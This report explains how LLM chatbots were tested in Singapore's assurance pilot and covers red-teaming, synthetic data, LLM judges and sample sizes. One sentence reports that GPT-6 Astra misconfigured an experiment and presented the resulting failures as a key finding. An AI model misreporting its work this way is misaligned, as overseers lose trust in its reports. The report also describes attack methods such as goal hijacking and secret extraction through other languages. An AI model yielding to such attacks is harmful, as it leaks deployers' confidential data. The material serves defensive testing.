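**Red-teaming** is useful when a system could too easily withstand a fixed list of prompts. The firm Vulcan attacked a manufacturer's internal chatbot, trying to make it reveal confidential designs and its own system prompt. Only staff could use the chatbot, but a dishonest employee could do a lot of damage with it. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025), safeguards that worked in English could fail in Chinese. RAG had made the answers more accurate, but it also meant that more material could leak.

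**Simulation** means creating unusual situations that don't involve an attacker. Resaro, another testing firm, took 100 typical queries for Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant and removed values, changed numbers and added logical errors. Real case files have such faults, and an investigator needs to know whether the assistant can handle them. Because Resaro started from ordinary queries, its test data could almost equally be classed as use-specific. Such overlap between categories may explain why the foundation's summary and chart disagree.

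### Changi Airport's chatbot

Changi Airport had one firm red-team its chatbot, AskMax, and another run simulations. AskMax answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. It filters each question, retrieves information from the airport's documents, has an LLM write a reply and checks the reply before sending it. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax*, the airport was mainly concerned about users' safety, public trust and its own reputation.

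PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, tested how AskMax responded to people trying to misuse it. The firm's software writes a hostile prompt, scores the chatbot's reply with an LLM judge and refines the prompt for another attempt. It can test 17 categories of bad behaviour, and the airport chose six:

- spreading false or misleading information
- tricking people or manipulating them
- hateful or discriminatory content
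- help with crime, including smuggling
- abusing or exploiting people
- physical violence

PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 prompts to a copy of the chatbot. It left out factual accuracy, which needs a different kind of test.

Guardrails AI simulated ordinary travellers to test the airport's chatbot for made-up answers, toxic language and over-refusal, which means declining questions that its documents answer. The firm drew up a set of typical users with the airport's business staff, then used an LLM to generate about 100 multi-turn conversations for every topic in the airport's documents. Whether 100 is enough depends on how rare a failure the airport needs to find.

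Each firm's testing could reveal problems that the other's might miss. A chatbot could pass PRISM Eval's test by refusing every request, but the over-refusal test would expose this. PRISM Eval's test could In turn reveal whether a chatbot that was polite and accurate with ordinary travellers would still help someone who asked cleverly enough about smuggling.

The airport changed its priorities partway through the simulation after the same patterns kept appearing. In Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025), Joe Chiu, a vice president at the airport, said the simulated conversations revealed "previously overlooked or under tested cases". Neither account describes those cases. Guardrails AI concluded that fixed test sets and red-teaming cover only a small part of what users do, and that testers need conversations that look normal but still strain the system. The firm sells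 simulation software, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the airport's change of priorities gives the conclusion some support.

Both tests were large but had limits. PRISM Eval's software was largely designed for bare LLMs, and one lesson of the exercise was that chatbots with filters and other safeguards need attacks tailored to them. The 27,000 prompts may therefore have tested AskMax less severely than you would expect from their number. Guardrails AI used the airport's documents both to generate the conversations and to check the answers. If a document gave the wrong terminal for an airline, AskMax could repeat the mistake and pass.

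The results were also hard to interpret, because PRISM Eval found no standard benchmark for the robustness of public-facing chatbots and no accepted threshold for calling one "sufficiently robust". It compared AskMax with the LLMs on its own leaderboard, but acknowledged that a chatbot with RAG differs considerably from a bare LLM. In the end, the airport judged the results by its own expectations of quality.

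### Local knowledge and local languages

The categories in PRISM Eval's software are broad enough to apply in most countries, but some kinds of offence depend on where the user lives. Fourtitude's chatbot, Assure.ai, answers questions from the public for Malaysian utilities and government agencies. It runs on Claude, and the company feared that an LLM developed overseas would not know Malaysia's laws and customs on race and religion. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* says that AIDX also had trouble finding this knowledge.

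Fourtitude wrote 68 seed prompts, which are examples that a tester can expand into many more. They covered 34 sensitive topics, of which 11 were racial, 10 religious, 9 cultural and 4 about general safety. AIDX first gave these prompts to the chatbot unchanged, then rewrote each one ten times, using a different attack method each time, to produce 680 hostile prompts. One method was goal hijacking, which tries to replace the chatbot's task with the attacker's.

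Those 680 prompts still cover only 34 topics. The ten methods help to show whether a user can get round the safeguards on a topic by disguising the question, but they can't uncover a taboo that Fourtitude's staff forgot to include, so the seeds matter more than the final number of prompts. Even with good seeds, the two companies found that whether some answers were acceptable depended on local norms and legal precedents. They also struggled to decide whether a refusal was a successful defence or just unhelpful. Fourtitude returned in 2026 with a different tester, Dynamo AI, and a project on safeguards adapted to each jurisdiction, which the AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists.

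The newer cases add evidence about language. KBTG, the technology arm of a large Thai bank, has an assistant called Jingjai that answers employees' questions about insurance and benefits. Its users write in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai spelled with Roman letters. The AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* describes how Vulcan combined 11 threats, 29 attack techniques and these four ways of writing into 1,276 test cases. Native speakers wrote specific prompts in Romanised Thai to reflect how employees might type.

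Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English, although the sample was limited. Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but Vulcan examined the replies and found that Jingjai had not fully understood the prompts. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have mistaken this for better safety. Jingjai did well on prominent sensitive subjects, such as insults to the monarchy and the border dispute with Cambodia, but it showed a bias against people from rural Thailand that a list of topics from the news would have missed.

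Poor understanding can also make an application less safe. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a contest in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract secrets from simulated applications. One participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to succeed in English. In Khmer, the same application revealed its secret at once when asked whether it knew any special words. IMDA suggests that the application may not have recognised "special words" as another name for the information it was protecting. This is a single example, and IMDA has promised a full analysis.

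Language and culture are easy to confuse in these tests. A chatbot may give an offensive answer to a question in Malay because it processes Malay poorly or because it lacks information about the custom. An expert in IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) recommends testing cultural acceptability in a familiar language before testing it in others. Vulcan put the same attacks to Jingjai in all four forms, which also helps to separate language problems from cultural ones.

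### Matching the data to the risk

Testers can miss a risk that the deployer named, even when they create all the test data themselves. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore trains medical students with a voice chatbot that plays a patient. One of its concerns was bias, particularly that the chatbot might understand some accents and speech patterns less well than others. The AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* says that the testing firm Knovel Engineering created all the test data. Its testers asked 29 clinical questions in a warm, a neutral and a curt voice, in both English and Chinese. Tone made no difference to the chatbot's behaviour. But the bias test did not vary the accent, so it left the university's original concern largely unanswered.

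MangaChat came closer to matching its data to its risks. The company's chatbot offers early emotional support to children and young people aged about 7 to 17, in four stages: an opening chat, a structured questionnaire, an assessment and a safety net for crises. The AI Verify Foundation's *Chatbot for Children and Youths* reports that AIDX chose different risks to test at each stage. It tested for made-up facts in the opening chat and the safety net, but not in the two middle stages, which mostly follow set questions and had no suitable ground truth to compare the answers with.

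AIDX used a benchmark of 1,070 prompts for undesirable content and data leakage, and turned realistic scenarios from MangaChat into attacks. To test the safety net, it wrote different expressions of suicidal feelings and compared the chatbot's responses. This test is sensible because a child in distress may not use the words an adult would expect. However, the published account doesn't mention children or young people writing or checking any of the prompts, so it is hard to know how closely the wording resembles theirs.

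### Why test data is hard to find

Thirteen of the 17 pilot participants named finding or generating relevant test data as a challenge. The next most common difficulties, confidentiality and technical access to the application, each affected five.

New applications have few past conversations to use as test data. Some applications don't keep detailed enough records once they are in use, and companies may have to remove personal details before sharing the records they have. Sina Wulfmeyer of Unique, whose investment research assistant took part in the pilot, described test data as "very hard to get" in financial services.

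Experts also have to set the correct answers for past records. Changi General Hospital had old medical reports, but they needed new annotations before SoftServe could run automatic tests, and the AI Verify Foundation lists getting continued help from busy specialists as one of the difficulties. Testers can't easily replace these specialists. The AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* reports that when Knovel Engineering tested a management chatbot for the property group City Developments, Knovel's staff found it hard to write effective attacks because they were not finance experts. They made progress by adapting known attacks to City Developments' terminology and data.

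Some of the trouble came from the pilot's setup, in which outside firms had a few weeks to test products they had never seen, often without access to internal records. An in-house team with a year of conversations on file should find the work easier, though it would still need experts to label them.

### Where synthetic data misleads

Many testers fill the gap with synthetic data, which an LLM or another program generates. In 2024, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 experts on responsible AI for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025). The builders thought evaluating these systems at scale would be infeasible without help from other models. They mostly checked the synthetic data by "spot-checking" or "eyeballing" it, and they struggled to generate accurate data about under-represented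 groups. All the builders worked in the United States, but the pilot's participants relied on synthetic data for similar reasons.

The risk is greatest when the same kind of model writes the questions and answers them. Suppose an LLM reads a road safety manual that tells motorists to "maintain a safe following distance in wet conditions". It might write the question "What should motorists maintain in wet conditions?" A chatbot's search will find the right passage easily because the question repeats the passage's wording. A real driver might ask how close they can get to a lorry in the rain, which makes the passage harder to find. If a similar LLM also writes the reference answer, it may misread the manual in the same way as the chatbot, and the test will count the shared mistake as correct.

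Experiments support part of this worry. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had LLMs write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. The new questions were often valid and cost far less than the originals, but LLMs scored higher on them than on the questions people had written. A high score on synthetic questions may therefore overstate how well an application will do with real ones.

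A deployer could reasonably use synthetic questions to tune the search in a RAG system, but should be wary of using them to choose the LLM. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared synthetic questions with human-labelled ones on four datasets. When only the search settings varied, both kinds of question ranked the versions in much the same order. When the LLM varied, the synthetic questions no longer ranked the systems reliably, possibly because the style of the synthetic data favoured certain LLMs.

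Testers in Singapore ran into related problems. AIDX tested HealthHub with 50 seed prompts and 700 synthetic ones, and reported that synthetic attacks often did not resemble the behaviour of real users. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes the firm's test of LawNet AI, which answers lawyers' questions about Singapore law. Resaro found that general-purpose synthetic data was not built for specialised fields. A newer judgment can supersede an older one, so a question generated from the older case may come with an outdated answer. Small changes in wording can also change the correct legal answer, and a question without enough context may have several correct answers.

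Seed prompts from the deployer and prompts written by native speakers reduce these problems because they come from people who know the users. Testers still need to check what the LLM does with those prompts.

### How other practitioners work

The pilot's participants had help from specialist testers and a government agency, which most teams don't have. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on LLM products, mostly with models made by others. Their methods ranged from systematic evaluation to "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and forms an impression. The paper also summarises an earlier study of Microsoft teams, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort and 46.5% of respondents said they chose their measures ad hoc. So even a company with Microsoft's resources was far from following the orderly sequence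 of risks, measures and data in the Singapore case studies.

Earlier research that van der Maden and colleagues review agrees with the pilot that practitioners found standard benchmarks of little use for their own products and that labelling data by hand was very expensive. Van der Maden and colleagues consider informal checks a necessary response to systems whose outputs vary, and want to help teams build on them. They disagree with the common view that these checks are a stopgap until better measures arrive. Their position has some merit, since a person who tries a chatbot for an hour may notice a problem that nobody had listed as a risk. But an impression is hard to repeat or to show to an outsider, so it can suggest what to test but can't provide much assurance alone.

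Some of the teams interviewed had collected plenty of results but couldn't use them to improve their systems, because they didn't know whether a failure came from the prompt, the search or the model. For a RAG application, it would help if each test case recorded the correct source passage as well as the correct answer, because the team could then check whether the search had found that passage.

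## Scoring the system's answers

Testers can mark multiple-choice answers with an answer key, but most applications in Singapore's pilot wrote free text. Free text is harder to mark because two good answers to the same question can share almost no words, and a single wrong digit can make an otherwise good answer bad.

### Five kinds of scorer

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) distinguishes five kinds of scorer and counts how many of the pilot's 17 applications had each. The totals in its table don't match those in its text:

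| Scorer | How it works | Total in the table | Total in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | A person reads the answer and marks it | 14 | 13 |
| Fixed rules | A program checks the answer against conditions that somebody has written | 9 | 10 |
| Text-similarity measures | A formula measures how close the answer is to another text | 5 | No figure ("less popular") |
| LLM judge | An LLM marks the answer according to instructions | 13 | 14 |
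| Smaller models | A small model trained for one job, such as spotting insults, classifies the answer | 4 | 4 |

Many applications had several scorers, so the totals add up to more than 17.

The totals in the table and the text differ by no more than one, but human experts come first in the table and LLM judges come first in the text. The AI Verify Foundation made the same mistake in the report's May 2025 edition and didn't correct it in June. The report's web version gives only the text's figures. Borderline cases may explain some of the difference. Notes under the table mark two applications, Changi General Hospital's and Tookitaki's, for which an LLM extracted facts as part of the evaluation, and people could disagree about whether that counts as an LLM judge. Human experts and LLM judges each scored 13 or 14 applications, depending on the count used, and fixed rules scored 9 or 10.

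Expert judgement is the usual standard for scoring answers, but experts work slowly. Verify AI sent about 160,000 queries when it tested the insurer's road safety chatbot. At a minute per answer, one person would need more than 2,600 hours to score them all. Verify AI used an LLM judge for nearly all the scoring, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025).

Fixed rules are fast, give the same result every time and are easy to inspect, but they need answers with a predictable form. Verify AI used them to check whether the chatbot cited the right passage and whether it had refused to answer. The refusal check showed that many of the answers counted as errors were refusals, not false advice. The insurer could reduce refusals by loosening the chatbot's filters, but this would not reduce false advice.

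Text-similarity measures can score free text, though crudely. One of them, cosine similarity, converts each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A score of 1 means the same direction. Unique's *AI Verify Foundation*, a page about the test of its investment research assistant, mentions thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 for the similarity between an answer and the correct one. However, "the fund charges 0.5% a year" and "the fund charges 5% a year" would probably get a high score, although one fee is ten times the other. Standard Chartered's test used cosine similarity for a more suitable purpose, to check whether the bank's tool wrote similar emails when given the same input twice.

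Testers also have to decide how much of an answer must be right. Knovel Engineering tested a document assistant for HTX, Singapore's science and technology agency for public safety. The AI Verify Foundation's *Productivity Co-pilot* explains that a summary scored 1 if it stated every essential fact correctly and 0 otherwise. If a summary needs eight facts and the assistant gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 66% of its summaries will pass. This strictness makes sense when one missing fact could mislead an investigator, but a score of 0 doesn't show whether the assistant missed one fact or all eight.

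Knovel also had trouble deciding what counted as a made-up fact. The assistant often drew conclusions from its source documents instead of quoting them, and some of those conclusions were useful. LLM judges and human experts both need instructions on which conclusions to count as made up.

### Singapore Airlines' search assistant

Splitting an answer into separate claims gives a more detailed score. Resaro used this method on Singapore Airlines' search assistant, which answers travellers' questions on the airline's public website, using RAG to search only the airline's own databases. The airline was not one of the pilot's 17 deployers. It had already tested the assistant internally before IMDA worked with it and Resaro on an outside test.

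Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* lists five risks, including offensive answers and leaks of private data. After allowing for the airline's safeguards, Resaro focused on inaccurate or incomplete answers, which could cost travellers money.

The test set had 2,800 questions. Resaro generated about two-thirds of them with its own software, which uses an LLM, and made the rest by altering questions from the airline's internal tests, for example by adding misspellings or replacing words with synonyms. Few if any were therefore exactly as the airline's staff had written them, so the doubts about synthetic questions apply here too. The airline supplied correct answers for its own questions, along with the documents that the search should find.

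To score the assistant's answer, an LLM first split it and the correct answer, called the reference answer, into claims. In Resaro's example, a sentence saying that travellers need a visa and that their passport must be valid for at least six months contains two claims. A judge LLM then compared the claims in the two answers.

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant what they need to enter a country. The reference answer contains six claims: the traveller needs a visa, a passport valid for six months, two blank pages in the passport, a return ticket, an arrival card and a vaccination certificate. The assistant's answer contains five claims. It includes the first four requirements, leaves out the arrival card and the certificate, and adds that the visa is free, which the reference answer doesn't support.

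- **Precision** is the share of the assistant's claims that the reference supports: 4 of 5, or 0.80.
- **Recall** is the share of the reference's claims that the assistant covers: 4 of 6, or 0.67.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73.

F1 stays closer to the lower of precision and recall than an ordinary average would. An answer with perfect precision but a recall of 0.1 would have an average of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.18. An assistant therefore can't get a good F1 by making one safe claim and leaving out everything else.

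All claims count equally, however, so leaving out a mention of the vaccination certificate lowers recall as much as leaving out a remark about blank pages. Resaro acknowledges this and suggests weighting claims by importance in future tests. It also recommends measuring how clear the answers are and running each question several times, because an LLM's answers vary.

The scores also depend on two steps that LLMs carried out. If the first LLM leaves two requirements together as one claim, precision and recall can change even though the answer is the same. The judge LLM can also make mistakes, and Resaro doesn't describe comparing the LLM's marks with those of human experts.

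### Finding the faulty part

An F1 of 0.73 doesn't show the airline what to fix. Resaro therefore scored the search and the writing separately. Retrieval precision measures how much of what the search returned was relevant, and retrieval recall measures how many of the necessary documents it found. Faithfulness measures whether the claims in the answer are grounded in the documents that the search returned. In the traveller's example, these scores would point to different faults:

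| Problem in the answer | Scores for the parts | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| The arrival card is missing | Low retrieval recall | The search didn't find the page about arrival cards |
| The arrival card is missing | High retrieval recall | The search found the page, but the LLM left the requirement out |
| The answer calls the visa free | Low faithfulness | The LLM made it up |
| The answer calls the visa free | High faithfulness, low retrieval precision | The search returned a page about another country, and the LLM repeated it |

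If all three scores are high and the answer is still wrong, the airline's documents or the reference answer may be out of date. Resaro also compared the scores for ordinary and altered questions. If misspellings lower the retrieval scores, for example, the airline should improve the search before changing the LLM.

The AI Verify Foundation warns that tools measure faithfulness in two ways. Some check whether the documents support a claim, while others check only that the documents don't contradict it. If the airline's documents don't mention a visa fee, the claim that the visa is free fails the first check and passes the second. A buyer comparing two products' faithfulness scores should find out which definition each tester used.

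Unique's assistant had separate search scores too. One of them, mean reciprocal rank, depends on how high the first relevant passage appears in the search results. A question scores 1 if that passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/4 if it comes fourth, and the tester averages these scores over all the questions. The measure is useful if the LLM reads only the top few results.

### Changi General Hospital's summariser

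At Changi General Hospital, published rules determine which recommendation should follow from the extracted facts, so SoftServe could check each step with ordinary programs instead of an LLM judge.

SoftServe first needed the application's and the experts' answers in a form that a program could compare. The hospital's team changed the application's instructions so that it listed its eight facts in labelled fields instead of a paragraph. SoftServe added the application's recommendation and converted the experts' answers for the roughly 100 reports to the same format. It also turned the US guidelines that the hospital follows into Python code that could work out the recommendation from any set of facts.

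The AI Verify Foundation's case study lists five tests:

- Test A compared the application's facts with the experts' facts.
- Test B compared the application's recommendation with the experts' recommendation.
- Test C looked for contradictions among the application's facts. If it found no adenomas, a type of polyp, it shouldn't give a size for the largest one.
- Test D used the coded guidelines to check whether the application's recommendation was consistent with its own facts.
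- Test E would have checked the experts' answers for consistency, but SoftServe did not run it during the pilot.

The summaries that gave the right recommendation despite a wrong fact failed test A and passed test B. Suppose, to simplify, that the guidelines recommend another colonoscopy in three years for anyone with at least five polyps or with any polyp of 10 mm or more. One patient has six polyps, the largest 12 mm. The application misreads 12 mm as 4 mm but still recommends three years because of the number of polyps. If it makes the same mistake for a patient with two polyps, one of them 12 mm, it will recommend too long a wait.

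A test of final outputs would reveal the fault only if the sample included someone like the second patient. Checking the facts reveals it in both cases and gets more information from the same reports, since 100 reports with eight facts each allow 800 comparisons of facts but only 100 of recommendations.

The facts in the summary should be scored as well as the recommendation, because doctors see them and may rely on them for other decisions. A recommendation that is right by luck, despite wrong facts, is also poor evidence about how the system will perform on the next patient. Correct facts with a wrong recommendation would suggest that the application had misapplied the guidelines.

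SoftServe's checks also had weaknesses. The Python rules left out some unusual cases, and the reasons for some recommendations were unclear when compared with the guidelines. Because SoftServe didn't run test E, an apparent error by the application could have been a mistake in the experts' answers. According to the main report, an LLM extracted facts for this evaluation. If this included helping to put the experts' answers into the eight fields, the LLM's mistakes would also have counted against the application.

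Extracting facts one at a time scored as more accurate than extracting them all at once. According to the case study, however, the reference set that the test treated as correct was made up of the facts extracted one at a time, so the comparison was bound to favour that method. The hospital would need a separate test to find out how much it helps.

SoftServe suggested that the application quote the words it took each fact from, such as "8mm sessile NICE 2 rectal polyp" for the size of the largest adenoma, so that a doctor could check the fact quickly. SoftServe also suggested confidence scores, so that the application could send doubtful cases to a person.

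Testing the steps takes more work than testing the final output, and the AI Verify Foundation recommends it mainly where mistakes could have serious consequences. The tester also needs access to those steps. Verify AI could see only the road safety chatbot's final answers, and it found hallucinations hard to verify without the passages the search had returned.

### Calibrating an LLM judge

Testers can't easily write code to check many qualities of an answer, such as whether a chatbot's reply offends a religious group or whether a translation reads well. The AI Verify Foundation considers LLM judges unavoidable in many such cases because experts are too expensive to use at scale.

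Leigh Bates of PwC, which sells testing tools built on LLM judges, adds that the judges don't get tired and can keep scoring answers after release. Bates also acknowledges that the results depend heavily on how the tester words the judge's instructions, and that it is hard to see why a judge gave a particular mark.

To calibrate a judge, the tester has experts and the judge mark the same sample of the application's answers, then compares the results. Shahul E.S. of Ragas recommends choosing one to three qualities to measure, such as the correctness of an answer and the accuracy of its citations. The experts should also write down why an answer fails, because a good explanation can help improve the judge's instructions. After the tester finishes adjusting the instructions, the judge should be tested on a new sample, because the judge may do unusually well on the answers used to make the changes.

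The simplest summary is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts agree, but this can be misleading. If 4% of a chatbot's answers are faulty, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts 96% of the time. Testers therefore need both sensitivity, which is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags, and specificity, which is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1.

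Verify AI compared its LLM judges with human annotators and relied on the judges that gave the most consistent marks. It concluded that an LLM judge was "viable but unreliable without additional safeguards". Comparing the judges with people is a more important safeguard than checking their consistency, because a judge that passes every answer is perfectly consistent even when the answers are wrong.

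Experts also make mistakes and disagree, for example about which of the HTX assistant's conclusions were reasonable. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a judge reproduces the experts' marks, so they can't correct a mistake the experts share.

### Correcting the result

Even a fairly good judge can distort the measured fault rate when faults are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 are faulty, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The judge flags 32 of the 40 faulty answers, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 960 acceptable ones, which is 48. The tester sees 80 flagged answers and reports a fault rate of 8%, twice the true rate.

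If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the calculation can run backwards:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For this chatbot, that is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.75, which gives 4%. The formula treats flagged answers as the sum of real faults that the judge caught and acceptable answers that it flagged by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The same method estimates how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect medical test.

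A judge's errors can make a system look more or less accurate than it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. It overstates the accuracy of any system that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of better ones. A system that is right half the time appears to score 60%, while one that is right 90% of the time appears to score 84%. The measured gap is 24 percentage points instead of 40, so a real improvement may look disappointing.

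In practice, testers have to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample that experts have marked, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues simulated tests with 1,000 answers and another 200 marked by experts. The range of uncertainty around the uncorrected score almost never included the true accuracy, while the range around the corrected score included it about 95% of the time. They also tried the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better reply. The correction reduced bias for all six models, but the ranges were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

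If experts have to mark answers anyway, a tester could skip the judge and estimate the fault rate from the experts' marks alone. Lee and colleagues worked out the condition under which the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than this for the same amount of expert work. A judge that recognises correct and incorrect answers equally well must be right at least about 85% of the time to have any advantage, and the threshold is higher unless about half the answers are wrong. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

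Rare faults make the condition harder to meet. The judge in the chatbot example does not meet it under Lee and colleagues' formula, so a tester with 200 expert marks would estimate the fault rate more precisely from those marks alone. The judge would still help experts find faults, because the 80 answers it flagged would contain 32 real faults, compared with about three in a random 80.

### When the correction fails

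The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J and measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the chatbot example J is 0.75. If it were 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the numerator would become an error of ten points in the result. If the judge in the example had flagged only 3% of answers, the corrected fault rate would be below zero, which is impossible and would suggest that the sample was too small or that the judge behaved differently on the new answers.

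Comparisons between systems go wrong more easily. A company might measure a judge's error rates on its old chatbot's answers and then use the same rates to score the new one, which avoids a second round of expert marking. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes, equally often, on both chatbots' answers. Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on maths and biology questions from a knowledge benchmark.

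In maths, the judges were about equally good at marking both models. In biology, the harder subject, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. A second judge showed a similar gap. One biology comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the weaker model higher, and its uncertainty range did not reveal the mistake. Fiedler recommends that testers measure and report J separately for each model. This removes much of the benefit of calibrating only once, at least until the tester has established that the judge treats the models alike.

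Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the score from the expert-marked sample and uses the judge's marks to refine it. In Fiedler's simulations it worked better with weak judges and with differences between models, partly because it needs expert marks for each model. But Lee and colleagues found that it becomes biased if the share of faults in the expert-marked sample differs from that in the test set. Testers create this problem when they add faulty answers to the sample to learn how well the judge catches them. The Rogan and Gladen formula suits such a sample better, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

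### Whether models favour their own work

A judge's error rates may differ between systems because LLMs tend to favour their own text. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability does not reduce this self-preference and can make it worse.

A model can also misjudge its own work for reasons unrelated to style. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge that missed the same error might have praised the finding.

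Bates warns of the same danger in application tests where the judge and the application use the same or related models, but adds that PwC had not observed it in its own assessments. PwC has a commercial interest in LLM judges, though the kind of marking involved may also explain its experience. A judge has much less room for favouritism when checking whether a reference answer mentions a visa than when choosing between two essays, so Resaro's method of splitting answers into claims probably offers some protection.

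Choosing a judge from a different developer is an easy precaution, but expert marks are still needed because a judge can also favour a style it didn't produce. When experts mark answers from the application under test, any leniency the judge shows towards that application lowers the judge's measured sensitivity, so the correction can allow for it. Marking another system's answers instead leaves this leniency out of the correction, and the corrected fault rate will be too low.

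## How many tests are enough, and what counts as a pass

Even with perfect scoring, a test covers only a small sample of what people will ask an application. A tester who finds no failures still has to allow for any that a larger sample would have revealed. The deployer then has to decide how many failures it can accept, which depends on how much harm each could do.

### What a few hundred tests can show

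Most testers in Singapore's pilot ran a few hundred test cases. According to the AI Verify Foundation, only PRISM Eval and Verify AI ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects took the deployer and the tester 50 to 100 hours in total, over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Participants didn't consistently share their computing and LLM costs, but these don't seem to have been significant. People's time probably limited testing more. For Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant, creating and checking the synthetic test cases took significant manual effort, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025).

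Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 100 questions, chosen independently and at random from those that users ask, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 3%, each question would have a 97% chance of passing, and the chance of all 100 passing would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. The tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out lower ones. The "rule of three" approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of tests, so 300 tests without a failure would rule out rates above about 1%. For a chatbot that handles 50,000 conversations a month, a 3% failure rate would mean 1,500 failed conversations.

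If 5 of the 100 answers are wrong, the best estimate of the failure rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. With 50 failures in 1,000 tests, the interval would run from about 4% to 6.5%. Ten times as many tests make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of tests.

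Many testers use a simpler formula, in which p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of tests:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 5 failures in 100, this formula gives 0.7% to 9.3%, which understates how bad the chatbot could be. For no failures it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the chatbot never fails. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes how averages behave in large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports 80,000 simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions each, with known true accuracy. At 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which gives the 2% to 11% range above. Free software can calculate both.

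In the Starter Kit, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases where the risk is higher. IMDA wants the tests to cover the relevant situations while people can still review the answers, and it doesn't offer these prompt counts as statistical guarantees. A system that passes all 50 prompts could still have a failure rate of about 6%, and one that passes all 200 could have a rate of about 1.5%. Small sets are good at finding common faults, since a fault that affects one answer in ten has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once in 50 tests.

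### Rare failures and the 10,000-prompt figure

In a guest article in the pilot's main report, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence requires about 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. IMDA repeats this figure in a footnote to the Starter Kit, but the correct number is about nine times as high.

A failure rate of 0.01% means one failure in 10,000 answers, so a single test has a 0.9999 chance of missing it. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is 0.9999^n. The number of tests needed to see at least one failure with a given confidence is therefore:

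n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − failure rate)

For Mohiuddin's example, this is ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999), or about 92,100. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only 63%. Mohiuddin may have used the number of prompts that would contain one failure on average, which is 10,000, but some samples of that size would contain several failures and 37% would contain none.

| True failure rate | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Tests for a 99.99% chance |
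|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 180 |
| 1% | 299 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,099 |

These numbers also depend on the scorer recognising every failure. If an LLM judge caught 80% of failures, the last figure would rise to about 115,000.

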